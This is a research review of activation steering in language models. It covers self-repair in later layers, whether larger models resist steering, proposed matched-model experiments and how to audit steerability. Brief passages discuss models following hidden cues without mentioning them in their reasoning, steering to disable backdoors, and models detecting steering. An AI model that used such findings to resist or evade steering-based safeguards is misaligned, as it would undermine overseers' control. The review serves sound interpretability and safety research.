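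Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to these restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers, the rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity did not lower the rate. But about half of the 26 features were no more active when the text was off-topic than when it was on-topic, so they do not simply detect off-topic answers.

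Models can also sometimes report that someone has added a vector to their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that this ability comes from post-training, not from pretraining. But models that detect steering don't necessarily resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to detect steering, and they became easier to steer.

### Whether size is the cause

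McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Llama 3.3 70B was the only large Llama model in the study, and it came from a later release than the 8B model. Gemma 2 27B is three times the size of Gemma 2 9B but did not show the effect either, so if size matters, it may matter only above some threshold or in some families.

The choice of layer is another confound. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth, leaving more than 40 layers to process the disturbance, and Llama 3.1 8B at 59%, leaving about 13. They chose the earlier layer for the 70B model after seeing that it gave clearer results, and acknowledge that this could bias the comparison.

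Another experiment tested whether a small model could learn to recover from steering. Claude wrote answers in which it wandered off topic, admitted the mistake and started again, and Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned only on the part from the admission onwards. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not change.

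This fits the idea that successful correction requires an ability the smaller model lacks. However, the evidence comes from only one training recipe, which did not include steering, so the model was never trained to recover while a vector was pulling it off topic.

A prompt had a larger effect. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. The prompt had less effect on smaller models, which could mean that larger models are better at monitoring their text, or only that they are better at following this instruction.

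### Silent compensation in later layers

The idea of silent compensation comes from experiments that remove part of a model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and at several sizes, so it isn't specific to large models. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token.

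Self-repair may not be a reaction to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. They gradually changed the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict, and measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer:

E(λ) = own + γλ

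Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The coefficient γ is fixed for each component, and "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and it was negative in 52 of them. Those 52 oppose the signal even when it is normal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair.

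If added vectors meet the same kind of opposition, the consequences for steering are fairly mild. Suppose a vector raises the target's logit by 3 per unit of strength and the opposing components lower it by 1. The net effect is 2 per unit, so a 50% higher strength restores the original effect. The range of usable strengths narrows only if the model offsets the vector's effect on the concept more than its damage to the text. However, this linear relationship holds only within the signal's natural range, and strong steering may exceed it.

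*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) provides more direct evidence by tracking an added vector through the later layers. The difference between steered and unsteered activations, measured along the vector's direction, shrank exponentially across those layers. In a model that does not rescale its residual stream, this can happen only if later layers write in the opposite direction. This is evidence that models correct for steering, but not that larger models correct more.

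Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did find a related trend with size in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They replaced an early activation with a mixture of the activations from two unrelated prompts. The output barely changed while the mixture was close to either original activation, but changed abruptly in between. This change was more abrupt in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models, so the sudden switches that Gupta and colleagues saw between days of the week might be even sharper in larger models. However, the largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and Janiak and colleagues describe Gemma as a "notable exception" to their results.

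This damping affects some directions more than others. In six models with up to 9 billion parameters, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that the output was more sensitive to a single concept's direction than to a mixture of two. A vector that combines several concepts could therefore be damped more than one that represents a single concept. But the difference is small. With their fitted exponent of about 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone to have the same effect.

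### False answers in Gemma 3

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* makes the strongest claim about the working range. For the post, Claude tested Gemma 3 models of different sizes with the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (It is a falcon.) The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a single sentence about caracaras. At each steering strength, Claude measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model still solved.

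The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they gave the false answer and could still write code. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the false answer, so no strength of this vector worked on them. The author then tried a question about geography and one about planets on the three smallest models, and the range again narrowed with size.

Three questions and five coding problems are very little evidence, and the author presents the post as a warning sign, not a rigorous test. The vector is also a weak point. Hao and colleagues found that vectors built from a single example lowered MMLU scores by 31% in Llama 3 8B and by 60% in the 70B model. Vectors built from 89 examples caused no loss in the 8B model and an 8% loss in the 70B model. A poor vector may therefore do more damage in a larger model, which would produce the same pattern even if the model were not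 correcting for steering.

In the comments, the author suspects that most of the effect comes from factual recall. Larger models may store a fact more redundantly and across more layers, which would make it harder to override. For example, suppose steering can add at most 5 to the logit of "owl" before the text breaks down, in both a small and a large model. If "falcon" leads "owl" by 2 in the small model and by 8 in the large one, only the small model gives the false answer, even if steering changes the logit difference at the same rate in both.

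One commenter argued instead that activations in larger models may have a more complex structure, so that simple addition pushes them into unnatural states, and that better vectors might solve the problem. Another attributed the resistance to self-repair and suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only source. The developer of AntiPaSTO, the weight-based method that Clark tested on OLMo 3, reported no clear size limit in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

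### Results that point the other way

Billa tested five Pythia models, which is a useful series for this question because its developers trained every size on the same text. The table covers 23 of the controlled question families:

| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

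The number of steerable concepts in the first row rose from 5 to 9, but a concept counted as "steerable" if its linear accessibility was above 0.1 at some layer, which is not a measure of steering. The second row measures the effect of steering, and it shows no steady trend with model size. The effect was smallest in the smallest model, but the 410M model did as well as one 17 times its size. These results don't show that larger models are easier to steer, and they give no sign that larger models resist steering more.

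Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered two Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoder features related to refusal. For each feature, they looked for the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The table shows the share of features that failed to do so at any strength up to 20:

| Where they steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
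| Layer 20 in both models | 12% (77% of depth) | 2.7% (48% of depth) |
| Similar relative depth | 27% (layer 22, 85%) | 46% (layer 36, 86%) |

The comparison doesn't show an effect of size in either direction. The larger model looks much easier to steer at layer 20, but that layer is near the middle of the 9B model and well into the last third of the 2B model. At a similar relative depth, the smaller model looks easier to steer. The second row isn't conclusive either, because Khan and colleagues used the same grid of strengths at every layer, and many of the features that failed at layer 36 might have worked at a higher strength.

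Steering also works in some much larger models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering between English and Chinese works in Qwen 3.5 27B. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that behaviour shifted steadily as steering strength increased in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in Qwen 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The summarisation study described earlier found stronger effects and better coherence in larger models.

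### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they concern different targets. The experiments that found resistance usually steered against something definite. McKenzie and colleagues steered away from the user's question, and the Gemma 3 test steered against a known fact. A model that represents the question or fact more strongly is better able to return to it. But a request for a summary leaves the sentiment open, so a more cheerful summary is not an error the model could correct.

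Billa's results fit this account less well, because those vectors also push towards wrong answers, yet their effect did not shrink with model size. The different measures may explain this. An average rise of 0.037 in the target's probability would seldom change the model's answer, whereas the Gemma 3 test counted only answers that contained the false word. The Pythia models may also be too small or too lightly trained to show the resistance, since they are base models and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters.

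Size can't be the whole explanation. The four models Raj compared all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, yet they differed in how far they could be steered without unacceptable harm to their other abilities.

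## Comparisons that can separate the explanations

Some of the explanations can be true at the same time. Several describe what goes wrong when steering fails: the strength or layer is unsuitable, the vector captures the concept poorly, no single direction represents the concept, or later layers counteract the steering vector. Differences in architecture, training and size may explain why these failures occur in one model and not in another. For example, preference training could make a model harder to steer by weakening the concept signal.

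The real disagreements are about whether steerability depends mainly on the concept or the model, whether a concept that resists steering is missing or only hard to reach with a fixed vector, and whether architecture or training matters more. Each view predicts something that the others do not:

| View | Result that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Strength and layer | The gap between two models closes once each has its own best layer and relative dose, with no change to how the vectors are built |
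| Weak signal | A gap remains after tuning, but better examples or a trained fixed vector close it |
| Nonlinear encoding | Even the best fixed vector fails, but a change that depends on the activation works |
| Architecture | Models trained on the same text differ on most concepts when only one design choice differs |
| Training | Checkpoints with the same design differ, mainly on concepts that the training stage covered |
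| Self-correction | For equal pushes at the steering layer, less of the push survives to the last layer in the larger model |

### Correlations between models

If steerability is a property of the concept, the same concepts should be easy to steer in every model. Tan and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared how steerable concepts were in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The rank correlation was 0.77, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. It fell to 0.59 when they changed the prompts between building and testing the vectors. They also compared Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and describe the correlations as high for every pair of models.

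Billa found that linear accessibility measured in one model can predict steering effects in another. Accessibility in Gemma 2 2B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in Qwen 7B and 0.88 with those in Llama 8B, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 when accessibility was measured in the steered model itself. Scores from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted the effects about as well. Across all pairs of models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.88.

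Some of this agreement could come simply from which concepts respond to steering at all, because about half of Billa's concepts hardly responded in Gemma. Suppose two models both respond on the same 12 of 24 concepts and fail to respond on the other 12, and the order within each half is random. The ranks from 1 to 24 have a variance of 47.9, and the difference between the halves accounts for 36 of it, so the expected rank correlation is still 0.75. A correlation of 0.85 may therefore be only weak evidence that the models agree on which of the steerable concepts steer best.

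Tan and colleagues used the same questions for both models, so a badly written dataset would give weak steering in both, even if its concept were easy to steer. A correlation across datasets could therefore partly reflect how well the datasets were written. Using two independently written datasets for each concept would separate the effect of the dataset from that of the concept.

### Why a perfect correlation would not settle it

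Here are invented slopes for two models on four concepts:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The ranks agree perfectly, yet model B is half as steerable on every concept. An analysis of variance shows how much each factor contributes. It starts with the squared distances of the eight slopes from the overall average of 0.375, which add up to 0.375 (by coincidence, the same number). It then splits that total:

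Model: 4 × [(0.5 − 0.375)² + (0.25 − 0.375)²] = 0.125

Concept: 2 × [(0.6 − 0.375)² + (0.45 − 0.375)² + (0.3 − 0.375)² + (0.15 − 0.375)²] = 0.225

Interaction: 0.375 − 0.125 − 0.225 = 0.025

The model accounts for 0.125/0.375, or 33%, of the variance, the concept for 60%, and their interaction for 7%. The interaction arises because the gap between the models is 0.4 on concept 1 but 0.1 on concept 4. It would disappear on a logarithmic scale, since halving a slope always subtracts the same amount from its logarithm.

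These shares also depend on which concepts the researcher picks. If model A had slopes of 0.56, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.44, and model B again had half of each, the model would account for 93% of the variance and the concept for 7%, even though model B would be as hard to steer relative to model A as before. The claim that "steerability is mostly a property of the dataset" therefore partly reflects how varied the datasets are.

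Nadaf reports average accuracy under steering for 12 tasks in six models. By the same calculation, 69% of the variation in these 72 figures comes from the task, 14% from the model and 17% from their interaction, which also includes noise because there is only one figure for each combination. Without the two hardest tasks (spelling words backwards and reversing the sentiment of a sentence), the shares are 47%, 24% and 29%. The task still has the largest share, but more than half of the remaining variation involves the model or is noise.

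Da Silva and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the concept being steered determines how well steering works. Across their much larger set of models, they found almost no pattern in which tasks function vectors worked on, except that the vectors worked poorly in many models for translating from English into another language.

### Tasks on which models diverge

The most striking counterexample in Nadaf's results is the task of naming a word's category (its hypernym). With steering, base Gemma reached 90% accuracy and base Llama reached 9%. With five worked examples in the prompt and no steering, the same models scored 92% and 9%. Steering brought each model close to its accuracy with examples, so the models may differ in how well they can do the task rather than in how well steering works on them. Nadaf's other results fit this reading. Within each of the six models, tasks with higher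 accuracy before steering also tended to have higher accuracy after it (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87).

Writing a word in capitals is a better counterexample:

| Writing a word in capitals | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Gemma 2 9B, base |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, no steering | 7% | 6% |
| Five examples, no steering | 86% | 100% |
| Steering | 41% | 72% |

Both models could do the task when given examples, and both nearly always failed without help, yet steering worked much better in Gemma. This gap may depend on how the prompt is worded. In Llama, accuracy under steering was 90% when the prompt was "The uppercase version of {X} is" and zero when it was "{X} in uppercase is", where {X} stands for the word. A comparison using only one of these prompts could have made Llama look highly steerable or not steerable at all. Braun tested several prompt formats, but on only one model, so that work can't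 show whether the wording affects some models more than others.

### Missing or hard to reach

Prompting is the simplest way to check whether a model has learned a concept, since a model that shows the concept when asked must have it. Failure is weaker evidence that the concept is missing. Base Llama did badly at naming categories even with examples, but Nadaf's nonlinear reader, tested on new words, had the right category among its top ten guesses 44% of the time. The rate was about 18% for the same reader trained on shuffled answers and 2% for the model's own output matrix.

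Base Llama's activations carry some information about categories, although the reader may have learned to predict the category from similar words. The control can't rule this out, because shuffling the answers also removes the link between similar words and their categories. The scoring may also understate Llama's accuracy, because a correct but different category, such as "animal" for "robin", would usually count as wrong. Accuracy under steering was 40% with the prompt "hypernym({X}) =" and at most 14% with the other seven wordings.

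Readers can't settle the question alone, since function vectors sometimes work where no reader finds the answer. A more direct test would compare interventions in this order:

1. Prompt the model, with and without worked examples.
2. Add the difference of means at its best layer and dose.
3. Train a fixed vector to produce the concept, and tune it in the same way.
4. Train a method whose change to the activation depends on the activation.

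If step 3 works where step 2 failed, the difference of means gave a poor direction, which favours the weak-signal view. If only step 4 works, that supports the nonlinear view, although a flexible enough method could teach the model something new instead of using what it already represents. Training the same method on randomly assigned labels would show how much it can achieve without a real concept.

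Raval and colleagues skipped step 3 when they compared linear and curved steering in Phi 3.5 mini, so their results don't show whether the direction was poor or the concept has no single direction.

### Architecture or training

Nadaf's six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, so the 14% of variance between them can be split further. Of that 14%, about two thirds comes from differences between model families, 27% from instruction tuning, and the remaining 7% from tuning helping some families more than others. Architecture cannot explain the 27%, because it is identical within each pair. The differences between families could come from architecture or pretraining, since families differ in both.

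In this experiment, post-training affected accuracy under steering as much as some differences between model families did. Averaged over the 12 tasks, accuracy under steering was 47% in base Llama, 68% in instruction-tuned Llama and 67% in base Gemma. Better unsteered answers don't account for most of the rise within Llama, because accuracy without steering rose by only 6 points (from 22% to 27% after rounding).

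There is less evidence on architecture. Billa found that in two recurrent models, Mamba 1.4B and RWKV 1.6B, the output matrix could not decode answers through roughly the first 70–80% of layers, much as in the transformers. The late appearance of readable answers is therefore not specific to attention. But Billa did not steer the recurrent models, so the result doesn't show whether they respond differently to an added vector.

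Larger surveys of released models would not separate the two causes either, and Da Silva and colleagues suggest controlled experiments as future work.

### The missing experiment

A controlled experiment would need two sets of models. Models in the first set would train on the same text in the same order and differ in a single design choice, such as pre-norm versus peri-norm, or full versus grouped-query attention. Models in the second set would share an architecture and differ in one training stage. Applying the same training stages to each design in the first set would also show whether a stage's effect depends on the design.

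The steering tests would then be the same for every model:

1. Choose about 30 concepts before seeing any results, and write two independent sets of examples for each. Drop a concept only if a prompt fails to produce it in every model.
2. Build a new vector for each model from the same texts. Include a random vector of the same length as a control.
3. Search every layer and a range of relative doses on half of the test inputs, and measure the results on the other half.
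4. Report the effect at a common relative dose, the largest effect within the working range, and the share of anti-steerable inputs.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with new samples of examples and, for models trained from scratch, new random seeds.

Reporting both effect sizes would show whether two models differ in potency, efficacy or both.

Training each design more than once is expensive, but it is necessary to separate the effect of the design from variation between seeds. Suppose that two pre-norm models trained with different seeds have average slopes of 0.50 and 0.44, and two peri-norm models have 0.47 and 0.41. The designs differ by 0.03 on average, but two runs of the same design differ by 0.06, so the experiment would provide no good evidence that normalisation matters. With only one run of each design, a researcher might have compared 0.50 with 0.41 and concluded that normalisation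 matters.

Some extra measurements would help to identify the mechanism. The signal-to-noise ratio describes the concept at the steering layer, and the length of the added push at each later layer shows how much of it survives. It would also help to know how strongly the later layers react to any push at all. Billa measured this sensitivity as:

λ = average of ‖f(h + aε) − f(h)‖ / a

Here f(h) is the set of logits the model produces from activation h, ε is a random unit vector, and a is 1% of the activation's length. The average is over ten such vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, steering tended to work better at layers with lower sensitivity, with a rank correlation of −0.71 across five types of question and 26 layers. Sensitivity and steering effects both change with depth, so this correlation does not show that sensitivity makes steering fail. Comparing matched models at the same layer would be more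 informative. If two designs had equally clear signals but different sensitivity, and only one steered well, the later layers would be the likely cause.

### What released models already allow

Released models already make parts of this experiment possible:

| Models | What they share | What differs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B checkpoints | Architecture and pretraining | Each stage of post-training | One size and one design |
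| Crystal checkpoints | Architecture | Amount of pretraining | Base checkpoints need some chat training first |
| Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base model | All of post-training | Llama's post-training data are not public |
| Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Training text | Size | Depth and width change together |
| Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B | Pretraining dataset and chat data | Recurrence or attention | Many design details change at once |

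The training half of the experiment could begin with the OLMo 3 checkpoints, because Clark tested them with a trained change to the weights instead of an added vector. Running the five steps above on them would show whether preference training also weakens ordinary steering, and whether it does so for all concepts or only those related to safety.

The easiest first test of architecture would be to repeat Paulo and colleagues' comparison of Mamba and BTLM, this time at matched relative doses. This could show whether dose caused the small gap they found, but not which design detail caused any remaining gap. Isolating the effect of normalisation or attention type requires purpose-built models. Researchers who study normalisation already train matched models, so adding steering tests to such a project would take far less work than starting a new one.

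The matched models would also need enough training, since steering had little effect on early Crystal checkpoints. If small models trained on little text all fail to respond to steering, the comparison would hide any effect of their design.

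## Whether steerability is stable enough to audit

An audit would measure how steerable a finished model is and report a figure that other people could rely on. A developer who plans to use a steering vector as a safeguard would want to know that the vector works on nearly every input. Someone about to release a model's weights might want to know how easily strangers could steer it into answering harmful requests.

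Both uses need a score that stays about the same when someone repeats the test with different prompts, another way of building the vector, new random seeds or another measure of success. The score should also change little after small updates to the model. If these changes move a model's score by more than scores differ between models, the score isn't much use for comparing models.

### Different prompts and tasks

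The closest test of stability across prompts comes from Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues built vectors to make the models mention the cue, and measured the change in the share of reasoning texts that did so. These are the changes on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions:

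| Cue | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Answer in the prompt's metadata | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Hint about how to fool the grader | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Unethical insider tip | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.18 |

Only Gemma 3 12B moved in the intended direction with every cue. The size of its effect also depended on the question set. With the professor cue, the effect was 0.06 on GPQA, 0.10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 0.26 on MMLU.

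Qwen was consistently steerable on only one of the three datasets, GPQA, where vectors built on any of the datasets made it mention the professor more often. But the effect there was small. In the 136 questions, steering made Qwen start mentioning the cue in 15% of cases and stop in 10%. The standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.15 + 0.10 − 0.05²) / 136] = 0.043

The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, which includes zero. The agreement among the three vectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nguyen and colleagues compared all of them with the same unsteered answers.

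A vector's effect depended more on the cue or dataset it was applied to than on the one it was built from. When vectors were transferred between cues, their effects correlated at 0.87 with those of vectors built for the new cue, but at only 0.11 with their own effects on the original cue. Between datasets, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22. The high correlations are inflated because chance variation in the unsteered answers shifts both measurements together. When Nguyen and colleagues took the two measurements from separate halves of the questions, these correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets.

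Most of that drop seems to be noise, since even two measurements of the same effect agreed only about that well. A reliable audit would therefore need many more questions. If 70 questions per cue give a reliability of 0.41, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.58 for 140 questions, and reaching 0.9 would take about 900.

The comparison between models is also weaker than the comparison between cues. All three models received the same raw steering strengths, which may have been too low or too high for the smaller Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each setting, so a difference between two datasets could partly come from using different layers.

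*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) looks less encouraging about transfer. It tested 36 vectors and found that traits showed up much less when vectors built from prompts about style were applied to summaries and emails. The vectors may have been wrong for the new tasks, or the traits may be harder for any vector to bring out in a summary. The results on cues make the second explanation quite plausible, and building a second vector from summaries and comparing it with the first would settle the question.

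### Different ways of building the vector

Nguyen and colleagues built each vector in four ways, and on MMLU all four raised Gemma 3 12B's rate by 0.24 to 0.28. One of the four didn't need examples of the model's own reasoning. On this evidence, an auditor could use any reasonable method to build the vector.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found the opposite. They built risk-taking vectors in nine ways for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 families). They then measured what the models did in two gambling games, one with cards and one with a balloon that may burst, and how the models described themselves in two questionnaires. The unit in the table is the standard deviation of the effects of eight random vectors at the same dose:

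| Source of the vector | Median effect on choices | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own cautious and risky choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as real if it was more than 3.5 of these units from the random average, in the intended direction. Vectors from descriptions and profiles had a real effect in none of the 40 tests on choices, but in 31 of 40 on questionnaires. Vectors from the model's own choices had one in all 16 tests on choices. An auditor who used only the games would conclude either that risk-taking can't be steered in any of the four models or that it can be steered easily in all of them, depending on whether the vectors came from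 personality descriptions or from the models' own choices.

The two studies probably disagree because they varied different things. The four recipes for mentioning cues all targeted the same behaviour, while the nine recipes for risk-taking were based on different ideas of what risk-taking is. Even the strongest vectors were narrow, as those built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

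Some of the effects also had little to do with risk. A vector derived from an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also steers the model towards large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such surface cues, the vectors derived from instructions kept 32% of their effect on choices, compared with 74% for those derived from the model's own choices.

The most worrying result for an audit is that steering could move a model's self-reports and its behaviour in opposite directions. Adding a vector for risky choices and subtracting one for risky self-description (or the reverse) produced this mismatch in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model. A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to check whether someone has steered a model towards risk. The study covers only one concept and measures single decisions from answer probabilities, so longer tasks might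 give different results.

### Different measures

Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive and don't depend on a judge's scoring, but an audit has reason not to rely on them alone. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used steering to try to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. A likely reason is that choosing a letter takes one token, while a written answer can go wrong at any of hundreds of tokens.

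An audit also needs random directions for comparison. A direction built from six questions in an earlier Anthropic study of hidden behaviour worked no better than random ones. No single steering setting switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model, so finding a setting that works on one member doesn't replace testing the others.

Measures of written text can disagree as well. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in English and in four other languages. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 2B, with each score on a scale from 0 to 2:

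| Method | Gain in concept, English / other | Loss of relevance, English / other | Loss of fluency, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| All layers, strength set per activation | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Steering with the difference of means produces the concept as strongly in other languages as in English, but it damages the text more than twice as much. On a score that combines concept, relevance and fluency, the method kept 46% of its English gain in the other languages, while prompting kept all of its gain.

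Yang and colleagues use the broadest set of measures of any study here. Eleven of their 15 measures cover side effects, including those on mathematics, social bias and compliance with harmful requests. They also rebuild each vector from five different samples of 24 examples and measure how much the results vary, as an audit would need to do. But they test only two sizes of Gemma 2, so their results can't show whether models keep the same ranking across measures.

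### Predicting the outcome early

An audit across many concepts, prompts and strengths would need a great deal of generated text. Fan and colleagues offer a way to reduce this with SteerBoost, a classifier that predicts whether a steered answer in ASTEER will be understeered, successful or oversteered:

1. Generate the first six tokens of the answer with the steering vector added.
2. Run the model on the same tokens without the vector.
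3. Compare the two sets of activations at the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens, at the steering layer and at six later layers. For example, measure how closely the difference between them still points along the vector.
4. Feed these comparisons to a set of decision trees trained on labelled answers.

The predictions are scored by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that label that are right) and recall (the share of cases with that label that the classifier finds). A classifier that always guesses the same label has an F1 of zero on the other two, so its macro-F1 is below 0.34.

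With difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on its training concepts and about 0.72 on 30 new ones; with probe vectors, it scored 0.65–0.69 on new concepts. The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the useful information. Steering outcomes are therefore fairly regular, and many failures can be detected from the activations before the model finishes a sentence.

SteerBoost found 87–93% of oversteered answers but mistook 20–37% of successful ones for understeered. Because these errors aren't balanced, an auditor who counted predicted successes could get a biased success rate, and the bias could differ between models. The tests cover new concepts and, for Qwen, another kind of vector, but they don't show that a classifier trained on one model would work on another.

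The predictions are more useful for choosing which strengths to try. When Fan and colleagues tried the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt, they found one that worked about 98% as often as a search of the whole grid did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. Measuring the share of prompts on which at least one strength works therefore takes much less compute.

But judging errors can inflate that measure. Suppose the judge wrongly labels 1% of failures as successes, independently each time. Over 45 strengths, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or 36%, even if no strength works. An auditor should generate a second answer at the chosen strength and count only that one.

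### One score or a profile

The best argument for giving each model a single steerability score is that buyers can use it to compare models and developers can notice when it changes. Averaging over many concepts also removes much of the noise in each concept's score. Tan and colleagues found that mostly the same behaviours steer well in different models, so an average over a fixed set of concepts might rank models sensibly.

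That argument fails if the models' order depends on the method, as it did in ASTEER, where Qwen and Llama swapped places when the kind of vector changed. The risk-taking results weaken it further, because the effect ranged from nothing to very large for the same models and concept. An average over the nine recipes would mostly reflect how many of each kind the researchers included.

Averaging across kinds of vector also loses information that different users need. Suppose model A has a success rate of 70% with one kind of vector and 10% with another, while model B has 40% with both, so each model averages 40%. For model A, someone worried about misuse should look at the 70%, because an attacker will pick the kind that works. A developer who can only use the second kind as a safeguard should look at the 10%.

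A profile that lists results by concept and method is therefore the better default, though it needs more trials to be precise. If an auditor spreads 400 trials over 20 combinations, each gets only 20, and a success rate of 20% has a standard error of 9 points. A single score is still reasonable for a narrow purpose, such as tracking how well one vector suppresses one behaviour.

### An audit in order

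An audit can follow much the same steps as the steering tests proposed earlier for matched models, with stricter checks on the measurement:

1. Fix the concepts, the examples and the exact claim before steering anything. "Risk-taking" is too vague, and "flips more cards in this game" is not.
2. Match the dose. Use several relative doses, from too weak to clearly too strong. Kocielnik and colleagues instead scaled each vector by how much activations normally vary along it, which is also comparable across models, but the two scales can differ, so the report should state both.
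3. Search layers and strengths on held-out prompts. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the prompts they then scored, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.
4. Repeat the test with random vectors at the same layers and doses. Include some that come from the real examples with shuffled labels, as Yang and colleagues did, because they resemble real steering vectors more than random numbers do.
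5. Let the model write freely, and score the concept, relevance and fluency separately. Have people check a sample of the judge's labels for each model.
6. Report an interval for every result, along with the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.

The fourth step needs more than a handful of random vectors if the auditor uses their spread as a unit. A standard deviation estimated from eight values has an error of about 27%, so an effect measured as 42 units could easily be 33 or 53. This unit also makes a model look more steerable if it reacts little to random vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their analysis in raw log-odds and found the same pattern.

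### How large the sampling error is

Suppose steering succeeds in 20% of 400 independent trials. The standard error is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

That is 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 16% to 24%. But the trials in an audit usually aren't independent. If they consist of 20 concepts with 20 prompts each, the results within a concept tend to be alike, because some concepts work almost everywhere and others almost nowhere. With m trials per concept and a correlation ρ between trials on the same concept, the standard error grows by a factor of:

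√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For m = 20 and an invented but plausible ρ of 0.3, the factor is 2.6. This raises the standard error to 5.2 points and widens the interval to about 10% to 30%. Most of the differences between models in ASTEER would be too small to detect with an interval that wide.

More prompts hardly help:

| Concepts | Prompts per concept | Trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 5.2 points |
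| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 4.9 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 1.6 points |

These figures apply if the audit's claim is about concepts in general and the tested concepts are a random sample. If the claim covers only those 20 concepts, differences between them do not add to the sampling error, and the standard error for 400 trials is about 1.7 points. Many audits could reasonably make the narrower claim, as long as they state it.

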